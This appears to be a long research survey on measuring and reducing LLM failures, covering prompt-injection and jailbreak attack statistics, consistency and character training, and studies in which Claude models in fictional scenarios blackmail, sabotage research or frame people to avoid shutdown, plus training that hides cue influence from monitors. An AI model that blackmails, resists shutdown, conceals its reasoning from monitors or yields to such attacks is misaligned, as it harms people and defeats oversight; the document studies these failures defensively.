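For Opus 4.5, assuming the same yield rate for every target is nearly right at 10 attempts and badly wrong at 100. A simple mixture fits much better. If 63 percent of the targets had a yield rate of 7.5 percent per attempt and the rest never failed, the success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7, 34 and 63 percent. A beta distribution fitted to the observed rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85 percent at 100. Three numbers can't establish the true distribution, and the targets that held for 100 attempts might have failed within a few thousand.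 But the curve is what one would expect if the model were firm on a substantial share of the targets and unreliable on the others.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures must also be concentrated on some targets, since 15 attempts succeeded about half as often as they would if every target were equally vulnerable. For Opus 5, the numbers are too small to tell. Its single-attempt success rate rounds to 0.2 percent, so it could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 percent. With equally vulnerable targets, the expected success rate over 15 attempts would then be between 2.2 and 3.7 percent.

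The difference between models is clearer than how each model's attack success rate changes with repeated attempts. One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. This difference in testing probably doesn't favour Claude.

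Results for individual scenarios show that successful attacks were concentrated in fewer scenarios than a uniform success rate would predict. Gray Swan had trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios, using earlier models, and it made 200 attempts on each. Against Opus 5 with reasoning on, 0.56 percent of the attempts in 40 coding scenarios succeeded. At a uniform rate, about 27 scenarios would have failed at least once, but only 13 did. In 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54 percent of attempts succeeded. At a uniform rate, about nine of these scenarios would have failed at least once, but all the successes were in one scenario, which must have failed in about 15 of its 200 attempts.

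The pattern was even stronger in web browsing, where there were ten attempts in each of 129 test environments. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and 3.7 percent of the attempts succeeded. All the successes came from 11 environments, where about 43 percent of attempts succeeded on average.

A developer can learn more from these counts than from the overall rates. The coding and computer-use tests had almost the same success rate per attempt, but a developer would need to work on 13 scenarios in one test and a single scenario in the other. But the counts are noisy too. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

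### Chance and variety of attack

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt is another draw from the same prompt, but in these benchmarks the attempts can differ in content. The later Gray Swan benchmark contains 1,130 different attacks on 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario. A rising curve may therefore mean that the model sometimes fails against an attack it usually resists, or that the attacker has found a different attack that always works.

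Suppose that 2 of 40 attacks on a scenario always work and the other 38 never do. A randomly chosen attack works 5 percent of the time. An attacker who tries 15 different attacks succeeds at least once 62 percent of the time, but one who repeats a single randomly chosen attack 15 times still succeeds 5 percent of the time. Now suppose that each of the 40 attacks works in 5 percent of samples. An attacker who makes 15 attempts then succeeds at least once 54 percent of the time, whether or not they vary the attack.

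The two cases look similar in a test that never repeats an attack, but they call for different responses. In the first, the developer can look for what the two successful attacks have in common. In the second, no particular attack stands out, and the model's general tendency to resist needs to improve. To tell them apart, a tester has to repeat each attack as well as vary it. Biroli's two budgets give the general formula. If the tester tries $N$ variations and samples each $M$ times, the chance that a target survives is

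$$\Big(\text{E}_a\big[(1-p_a)^M\big]\Big)^N$$

where $p_a$ is the success rate of variation $a$ and the average is over all the variations the attacker might try. If every variation has the same success rate, only the product $NM$ matters. The more the rates differ, the less repetition adds compared with a new variation.

A model's failure rate on a single attempt also depends on which attacks are used. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attempts succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5. When the organisers replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, Opus 4.5 failed 2.5 percent of the time. It had failed 4.7 percent of the time on the benchmark of strong attacks.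 Opus 4.5 therefore has at least three published single-attempt failure rates, the largest about nine times the smallest.

For every model in the competition, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. This is compatible with the flattening curves for Opus 4.5, because the competition counted every distinct successful attack, even in scenarios where an earlier attack had already succeeded. In about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

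### How often a successful attack works again

An attack that succeeded once may have been lucky. If an attack has yield rate $y$, it enters a collection of successful attacks with probability $y$ and then succeeds again with probability $y$. The expected success rate when a tester reruns the collection is therefore

$$\frac{\text{E}[y^2]}{\text{E}[y]}$$

The rerun rates for models A, B and C are 10, 100 and 75 percent. A rerun rate close to the original success rate means the successes were mostly luck, while a rate close to 100 percent means certain attacks work reliably.

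Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models. Many failed the second time, but at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models succeeded again. Only about 1 percent of all attempts against the Claude models had succeeded, so the reruns succeeded roughly 50 times as often as chance alone would predict. At those rates, about half of the variance in outcomes comes from differences between attacks and scenarios, and the other half comes from random variation between runs of the same attack.

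This estimate is rough because participants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it, and the organisers removed duplicates, so some successes may have taken more attempts than the records show. The rerun also used only a limited number of attacks from each combination of model and scenario. But neither problem could plausibly turn a rerun rate of 1 percent into 50 percent. Sampling noise and stable weaknesses both contribute to these failures, and neither explains nearly all of them.

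Some attackers need an attack that works every time, for example because one refusal would alert someone. The share of targets on which an attack succeeds in all of $k$ attempts is $\text{E}[y^k]$. As $k$ grows, this falls towards the share on which the attack always succeeds, while the share with at least one success rises towards the share on which it can ever succeed. The gap between the two is the share of targets with both successes and failures. After ten attempts, it is 65 percentage points for model A, 0 for model B and 10 for model C.

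Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) report that measured success drops by up to 30 percentage points when an attack has to work repeatedly. In their main comparison, requiring ten successes instead of one lowered measured success by 12 to 24 points. But the drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0. The repetition had mostly tested whether the judge would repeat its verdict, so the result is weak evidence about whether the target model would comply again.

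### False successes add up

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of harmless answers as successes, the chance of at least one false success in 100 such answers is 63 percent. At an error rate of 5 percent, it is over 99 percent. So an error rate that hardly affects a single-attempt test can account for nearly all the successes in a test with many attempts.

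In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, without any attack. When the model answered each request once, none of their three checks found any successes. They then sampled 100 answers per request at temperature 0.8.

| Check | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Answer contains no standard refusal phrase | 100% |
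| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Judge model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The crude check counted incoherent text as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. The stricter judge and the manual review agreed fairly well, though the manual review relied on one person's impressions.

Even 42 percent is a large increase from zero. If every request had the same yield rate, a rate of about 0.5 percent per attempt would produce this result. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers improbable without ruling them out, but they leave open how much of the increase is an artefact of sampling. To settle this, someone would have to read the successful answers and judge them against clear criteria.

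### From small tests to deployment

A deployed model receives far more prompts than any tester can try, and most of them differ. A developer may therefore want to know how bad the worst prompt among millions will be. That depends on the least resistant targets, unlike survival after many attempts, which depends on the most resistant ones.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this end from a small test. They measure the yield rate of every query in the test, even when the model has never visibly failed, and look at how the highest rate grows as the number of queries increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest rate among $n$ queries follows

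$$-\log y_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-d}$$

The researchers fit $C$ and $d$ to the ten highest rates in the test and extend the line to larger $n$.

Suppose the highest yield rate is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The highest rate should then be about 0.2 percent among 10,000 queries (an exponent of about −2.7) and about 1.7 percent among 100,000 (about −1.8). Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures.

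Measuring such small rates by sampling takes a very large number of samples. In most of the tests, Jones and colleagues therefore chose a specific harmful answer and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities. The queries asked Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest rate among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, 72 percent were that accurate. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the rates.

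A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can be narrow enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. The method also worked when the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. In that test, its predictions of when the highest rate would exceed 50 percent were correct 75 percent of the time.

A deployment can be risky even if no query has a high yield rate. For $n$ queries with one answer each, the chance of at least one failure is

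$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-y_i)$$

If an attacker sends a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. The researchers also forecast this overall chance by combining the measured rates with the extrapolated ones.

The forecasts can fail in several ways. They depend on only ten measurements, so a different sample of test queries could give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues also assumed that deployment would bring more queries of the same kind, but real attackers change their queries when they see what works, and the persuasion experiments show how much a change in framing can raise a yield rate. A model might also have a rare weakness unrelated to its ordinary borderline cases, such as an unusual kind of prompt that always works. If the test includes no such prompt, the weakness can't be inferred from the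 other yield rates.

The researchers checked their forecasts on sets of queries up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Forecasts for a model that receives billions of queries would have to extrapolate much further, and nobody can confirm in advance that the line stays straight that far.

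## Training models to ignore irrelevant pressure

Testing estimates a model's yield rates, and training can change them. Where developers should intervene depends partly on when models learn to yield.

### When yielding appears

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text. In post-training, it usually imitates example answers first (supervised fine-tuning) and then learns from comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimisation). Researchers often blame preference optimisation for sycophancy, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

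Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from 30 open model lineages. They used the same kind of pushback test on moral accounts as Huang and Zhang, but wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another. They mainly measured how much more often an opposing opinion overturned that verdict than a neutral remark did.

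In most lineages, models already yielded to opposing opinions before post-training, so preference optimisation adjusted an existing tendency. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when data containing instructions entered the mix. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded at the earliest checkpoint tested, while Apertus 8B hardly yielded until supervised fine-tuning raised the effect from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lineages, post-training changed the effect by a median of 11 points, upwards in some and downwards in others.

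Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers when the prompt expressed doubt without giving a reason, but they tested only 13 checkpoints from five lineages, so the choice of models may explain part of the difference. The source of the starting answer may explain more, since a model may be less likely to keep a verdict that researchers wrote for it than one it generated itself.

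The accounts on which a model yields were determined later in training. Huang and Cai measured how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern of yielding predicts the released model's, beyond what responses without pressure already predict. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the median for base models was 0.03, while checkpoints after preference optimisation mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.97. Models trained differently from the same base yielded on different accounts. In one account, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes-3 abandoned its verdict on this account from 12 to 94 percent, but only from 49 to 60 percent for Meta's own chat model, which was built on the same Llama base.

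One model's weak spots are therefore poor predictors of its sibling's. Huang and Cai didn't repeat any training recipe with a new random seed, so some of the difference between siblings could be due to chance.

### Using the model's own answer as the target

Consistency training is meant to remove the effect of pressure without requiring anyone to write better answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. Both start with a clean prompt $x$, such as a multiple-choice question or a harmful request, and add a cue to make a wrapped prompt $x'$. The cue might be a user's stated preference for a wrong answer, or it might be a jailbreak (text meant to get a model to grant a request it would normally refuse).

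In output matching, which the paper calls bias-augmented consistency training, the untrained model writes a response $y$ to the clean prompt. Training then makes that response more probable after the wrapped prompt by minimising

$$L_{\text{output}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x')$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If the developer's guidelines change, the updated model can generate new targets, whereas a fixed set of example answers would go out of date.

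Activation matching works on the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. Let $h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x)$ be the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and let $\theta_0$ be the parameters before training. The objective is the average squared distance

$$L_{\text{activation}}(\theta) = \text{E}_{\ell,t}\Big[\big\| h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x') - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The average covers all layers but only the text at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position was unstable. Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea by copying clean activations into a small Gemma model as it processed wrapped prompts. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent.

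### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The largest model they trained was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off. These are the results in percent:

| | Untrained | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided a suggested wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Accuracy with no suggestion | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
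| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

The improvement on sycophancy looks small partly because the untrained model already did well, choosing the suggested wrong answer 14 percent of the time. If its ordinary mistakes are spread evenly over three wrong options, it would have chosen that answer about 3 percent of the time without the suggestion, so the suggestion added about 11 points. After output matching, the suggestion added about 7 points. Both methods helped the Gemma models more, raising Gemma 3 27B from 68 to about 80 percent.

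Output matching almost eliminated successful jailbreaks on ClearHarm, but the trained model also refused many more harmless requests. Those requests looked harmful, so ordinary users would notice the increase less. The figures are also rough because the two sets had only 86 and 105 prompts. A likely cause of the extra refusals is that every target in the jailbreak training was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues had kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but granted when wrapped in a jailbreak. They expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data would reduce the problem.

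### What the objective rewards

Output matching has a simple optimum. Averaged over the responses that the untrained model might give to the clean prompt, the loss is

$$\text{E}_y\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x')\big] = H + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the clean responses, which training can't change, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. A perfectly trained model would therefore give each response the same probability after the wrapped prompt as the original model gave it after the clean prompt, so the two yield rates would be equal.

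Training a model to ignore irrelevant pressure removes the variance between wordings but not the variance between samples. Suppose a model grants a harmful request in 40 percent of samples when asked plainly, and always grants it when someone adds a sob story. If the training works perfectly, the model grants the request 40 percent of the time either way. It gives in to the sob story less often, but its response, which used to be the same every time, now varies between samples. If the model always made some error when asked plainly, it would also always make that error under pressure after training.

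Activation matching aims at the same result less directly. If the activations at the last token of the prompt are identical with and without the cue, the probabilities for the first token of the reply are identical too. The cue can still affect later tokens in the reply, because the loss doesn't cover the cue's own tokens.

Filtering the training targets changes which behaviour is optimal. If a model refuses a clean request in 60 percent of samples and the researchers keep only the refusals, training pushes it towards refusing every time. Filtering can therefore make an inconsistent model consistent, but someone first has to decide which responses are good. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a filter, their methods could make a model consistently unsafe.

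Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the clean responses are bad. They fine-tuned open models to have various faults, then applied consistency training. In models already prone to confirming users' wrong arithmetic, activation matching raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 19 points, and only 2 of 20 runs lowered it. Output matching raised it by an average of 10 points, but this could be chance because 7 of 20 runs lowered it.

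Africa and Mani explain that these models' clean responses often already contained the fault, whereas Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary models whose clean responses were mostly sound. This can explain why the sycophancy persisted but not why it grew, since copying the clean responses perfectly would leave the clean rate of sycophancy unchanged. The same two methods lowered reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by about 50 points. The outcome therefore depends only partly on the content of the clean responses.

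### Pressures not seen in training

Users and attackers will apply pressure in ways no training set contains. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared output and activation matching with two new methods. One matches the model's attention, meaning how much weight it gives each earlier token. The other matches activations inside its feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

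Averaged over five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, attention matching reduced the effect of sycophantic cues on held-out questions to 2 percent of its original size, and feed-forward matching to 19 percent. Both did better than output matching. Attention and activation matching also did best on jailbreaks, unlike in the Gemini experiment, so the ranking of the methods seems to depend on the model and the data.

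The researchers tested transfer from one kind of pressure to another only on Gemma 3 27B. In one test, a user rejected the model's answers 20 times in a row, and a judge rated from 0 to 10 how frustrated the replies sounded. In another, an attacker wrote the first words of the model's reply to a harmful request.

| Training | Effect of sycophantic cues (untrained = 1) | Frustration score | Extra compliance when an attacker starts the reply |
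|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy, feed-forward matching | 0.04 | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks, output matching | 0.42 | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Repeated rejection, output matching | 0.94 | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved the effect of sycophantic cues, which the training data didn't include. But this comparison has no model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, and fine-tuning on those can also have an effect. In a separate multiple-choice test, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised Gemma's resistance to suggested answers from 65 to 74 percent, while output matching on repeated rejection raised it to 71 percent. Part of the gain from ordinary instructions occurred because the model gave a readable answer more often.

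It is unclear whether the training on repeated rejection weakened resistance to jailbreaks, because the paper contradicts itself. Its main text describes a change from 0.49 to 0.87 on ClearHarm as more successful attacks, but its appendix presents the same numbers as more refusals.

Training transferred to new persona prompts in some cases but not others. When a prompt contained 32 innocuous facts about a harmful figure's life, an untrained Gemma model usually answered as that person. Output matching on facts about Hitler stopped this for all 43 other figures tested, both villains and heroes, and training on Gandhi worked equally well. But for the model trained on repeated rejection, the average score for safe answers rose from 53 to 63 out of 100 when such facts came before a question and fell from 78 to 48 when they came after it.

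Activation and attention matching, which match a model's internal states over the prompt, also can't correct for an attack that places words at the start of the model's reply. The model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so those words don't change its internal states over the prompt. Output matching can correct for them. When Gautam and colleagues used it to train models against this attack, the extra compliance fell to zero in both models they tested.

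### Correct hints lose influence too

The main objection to consistency training is that a model could meet the training objective by ignoring users altogether. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a hint about the answer. About 80 percent of the hints were wrong. The researchers used output, activation and attention matching, and a fourth method, rate matching, which rewards a model for choosing the suggested answer equally often with and without the hint.

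All four methods made the models follow wrong hints of this kind less often. The researchers then took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and added either a correct hint or a hint towards a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed each kind more than half the time. Training reduced how often they followed each kind by almost the same amount. The drop for correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

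How serious this is depends on how much evidence a hint provides. "I believe the answer is B" contains no argument, so a model can recognise a correct hint only from its own knowledge, which had failed on these questions. Most training hints were wrong, so it was reasonable for the models to learn to distrust them. But when users are usually right, their beliefs are some evidence, and the trained models would discount them in that setting too.

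The fix also depended on where the hint appeared. Gupta and colleagues compared hints placed before the answer options with hints placed after them. The untrained Llama followed both kinds about equally often. Activation matching reduced how often the model followed wrong hints by 82 percent when the hint came before the options, as it had in training, but by 17 percent when it came after. This is a concern for conversations, where a user's objection usually comes last.

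Gemma's apparent success after rate matching was partly a bias towards answering D. It chose D on 54 percent of questions when given no hint, and a model that always answers D seems to resist every hint towards A, B or C.

The researchers tried several changes to output matching. One version used the answer key to correct the target when the hint was right and the model's own answer was wrong. Another shifted the targets towards the hint, as if it had an 80 percent chance of being right. On Gemma, plain output matching reduced the influence of correct hints 1.26 times as much as that of wrong ones. The ratios for the two variants were 1.06 and 1.45, far above the 0.5 that the researchers required to call a fix selective, and both variants left the model less resistant to wrong hints than plain matching did. Placing training hints at several positions in the prompt made the fix work for hints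 at the end, but on Llama it halved the fix's effect on hints at the beginning.

They also examined a small group of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that carried the hint's influence to the answer before training. Resetting these heads to the state they have when no hint is given corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining hint-induced errors, compared with at most 12 percent for random heads. The training seems to weaken the signal through these heads rather than remove the pathway. In the philosophers' terms, it may partly mask the disposition to follow hints.

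Gupta and colleagues suggest rewarding correct answers instead of consistency. They cite an experiment that did this with hints that were right half the time. After this training, the models still benefited from correct hints.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

It matters less if a model misses out on a helpful bare hint than if it ignores a good reason. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested other common ways of reducing sycophancy, mainly preference optimisation, but not consistency training. For four open models and four sets of questions, they measured how often a model dropped a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given a reference note. On average, Llama 3.1 8B dropped 70.5 percent of its right answers and corrected 60.7 percent of its wrong ones.

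Training models to hold firm reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the model also became worse at using evidence. The largest trade-off was on a fact-checking task, where Llama 3.1's yielding fell by 33 points and its corrections fell by 54 points.

The count of nine includes some small changes. In one case, corrections stayed level when the note appeared alone and fell by 3 points when the user presented the same note as their own claim. The fact-checking result may also exaggerate the loss. Before training, Llama dropped 91 percent of its right answers on that task. Because the task has few possible verdicts, some of Llama's corrections may have come from switching just as readily when it was wrong, rather than from using the evidence. Ma and colleagues could have estimated how many by applying pressure without evidence to wrong answers,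 but they didn't run that test.

The two goals don't always conflict. On questions about obscure facts, the same training reduced Llama's yielding by 42 points and increased its corrections by 10. Training on both goals together helped, but in 7 of 16 combinations they still didn't both improve. Even success on both measures would be incomplete, because every note supported the right answer, so a model that accepted any note would get full marks.

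Ma and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations as it answers. The vectors for yielding ($v_y$) and for updating on evidence ($v_u$) pointed in similar directions, so changing one behaviour tended to change the other. The researchers removed the shared part:

$$v_y^{\perp} = v_y - \frac{v_y \cdot v_u}{\|v_u\|^2}\,v_u$$

They did the same for $v_u$. On one set of questions, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. On Llama 3.1, it fell from 2 to 1.

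### Average rates and variation between samples

Rate matching is the only one of these methods that trains directly on yield rates. Imran, Gupta and colleagues introduced it in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) because output matching also teaches a model not to mention the cue. In their tests, models trained by output matching mentioned the cue much less often even when it had changed their answer, which would make the influence harder for a monitor to notice.

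For each training question, they sampled 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. If $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the shares that chose the suggested answer with and without the cue, response $i$ to the prompt with the cue earns the reward

$$r_i = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p)$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if the response chose the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. With shares of 40 and 5 percent, a response that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns +0.14. The reward shrinks to nothing as the two shares meet. On cues not used in training, rate matching reduced cue following about as much as output matching in Llama 3.1 8B and more in GPT-OSS-20B, and it mostly preserved mentions of the cue.

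For the evaluation, however, Imran and colleagues sampled only one response per question with the cue and one without it. As in a pushback test without repeated sampling, some apparent switches are therefore just random variation between responses, which they acknowledge. But sampling noise alone would produce as many switches away from the cue as toward it, and switches away were much rarer, so noise can't explain most of the switching.

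None of the training studies seems to report whether outcomes for individual prompts became more consistent across sampling seeds after training. Gupta and colleagues used temperature 0 for their main test, and Ma and colleagues used it throughout. The error margins in the Gemini experiment reflect the choice of test questions. Gautam and colleagues sampled some prompts several times but reported averages. Africa and Mani repeated the training with five seeds for most models and found that the spread of the effects often exceeded the mean effect, but this is variation between trained models, not between one model's answers.

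A lower average could mean that a model has fewer boundary items, or that it has just as many but gives in less often on each. Testers would have to sample the same prompts many times before and after training to distinguish the two.

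## Training character and reasons

Consistency training needs examples of the pressure a model should ignore, and its benefits transferred unevenly to pressures outside the training data. Another approach is to train the values behind the resistance. Someone who won't forge a signature because it would defraud a person doesn't need to practice refusing every possible excuse for forgery. Similarly, a model that learned both the values and the reasons for them might resist manipulation in situations nobody thought to train on.

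### How training could pick out a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, explains why this might work. It credits the basic idea to earlier writers. On this account, a model has to learn during pretraining to simulate many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines in order to predict text by and about them. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

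On this account, every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Training a model to slip security flaws into code makes it say in unrelated conversations that it wants to harm people. Someone who secretly plants flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the Assistant becomes more like a malicious character. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, this effect disappears, because writing the code is then evidence only of obedience. Training on statements about an assistant can also change a model's behavior. A model trained on sentences saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German did so when told that it was Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of this.

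In the language of Bayesian statistics, the weight of a character $c$ after training on prompts $x_i$ and replies $r_i$ is

$$w_c \propto \pi_c \prod_i p(r_i \mid x_i, c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the character's weight after pretraining and the product measures how well that character would explain the replies. The yield rate on a new prompt is then an average over characters:

$$y(x) = \sum_c w_c(x)\,y_c(x)$$

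Here $w_c(x)$ is the weight of character $c$ once the model has read the prompt, and $y_c(x)$ is how often that character would give in.

Suppose a careful character that never gives in has 90 percent of the weight, and a gullible character that always gives in has the other 10 percent. If these weights were the same for every prompt, the model would give in 10 percent of the time on every manipulative prompt, like model A. Larsen's results count against a fixed mixture, since most requests had the same outcome every time. The account fits those results better if one character has nearly all the weight on most prompts and only certain prompts shift the weight to another.

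The account also implies that a model should be more consistent within a conversation than between conversations, because each reply is further evidence about who is speaking. This fits the persuasion study, in which models complied much more often after agreeing to a small request, and models' tendency to keep a verdict already in the conversation. But models would behave the same way if they were simply continuing patterns.

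Some of a model's internal features are active when it reads about people being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers artificially strengthen these features, the Assistant shows the same traits, so the model seems to use the same mechanisms for the Assistant as for other characters. Marks and colleagues remain unsure how complete their account is, and in particular whether a model might have goals beyond those of the character it simulates. If it did, the Assistant's consistency would be weaker evidence about what the model will do.

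### Writing a character into a model

AI companies have trained the characters of their chatbots for years without publishing the full methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of this training in *Open Character Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

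Training for each persona started with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements about its character. In the next stage, distillation, a larger model was given the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character, while the model to be trained answered the same prompts without the constitution. Preference optimisation then made the in-character answers more likely relative to the trained model's own.

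After distillation, the model generated more training data. It wrote 1,000 responses to each of ten requests for self-reflection, such as one for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers trained it on all 12,000 texts. They wanted the model to fill in details of the character that ten statements couldn't cover.

To test how deep the change went, Maiya and colleagues gave the models 500 new prompts and added one of eight instructions meant to break the character, such as telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted the persona from each reply. When only a system prompt had set the persona, the models often reverted to sounding like ordinary assistants. Activation steering preserved the persona well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The full training preserved it best on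 average, and also did better than distillation alone.

Steering also often produced exaggerated or rambling text. A judge model found the trained models' replies more coherent than the steered ones in 78 to 94 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in its ordinary voice, and the trained model had to continue when the user asked for more. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, on which 1 means that it identified every persona correctly:

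| | Distillation only | With self-generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

An out-of-character reply earlier in the conversation pulled the distilled models back towards their old behaviour, and the extra training made them much less susceptible to this.

These tests measure whether a persona has become the model's default, not whether the model resists manipulation. A user who asks a model to answer as its real self isn't necessarily manipulating it. A model that is playing a poet because of its system prompt can reasonably drop the act when asked, while a model trained to be a poet by default can reasonably keep answering in verse.

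The classifier also mostly measures style. In one example, a user asks where to buy steroids, and the original Llama and five retrained versions all decline to help, each in its own voice. A poetic reply that told the user where to buy them would still have counted as a success if the classifier had labelled it poetic. The same method produced the malicious persona, so a persistent character can be a bad one.

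### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested conduct rather than manner. In their three main tests, Claude acts as an agent in a fictional scenario where blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime would help it reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of cases across the tests.

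Training Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well had surprisingly little effect. The training worked much better when the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons. A small set of quite different conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked as well as the largest set of similar scenarios.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
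|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice also transferred better to separate tests, and it produced the best overall misbehaviour score on an automated audit covering a wider range of situations. Training on scenarios similar to the test had improved the test result without reducing misbehaviour on such audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without solving much of it.

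A released model shows a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

The drop from 15 to 3 percent is the best evidence of how much the reasons contributed to the improvement, because the assistant behaved well in both sets of examples. But to get the reasoning, the researchers had temporarily told the model to be open about its uncertainty, work within established rules and leave final decisions to humans, and they removed these instructions before training on the responses. The model may therefore have learned to act as if the instructions were still there, whether or not it learned from the reasons.

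The same question applies to the advice data. As a last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. But the rewriting could have improved the responses' conclusions and tone as well as their reasons.

### Changing what a model expects of an AI

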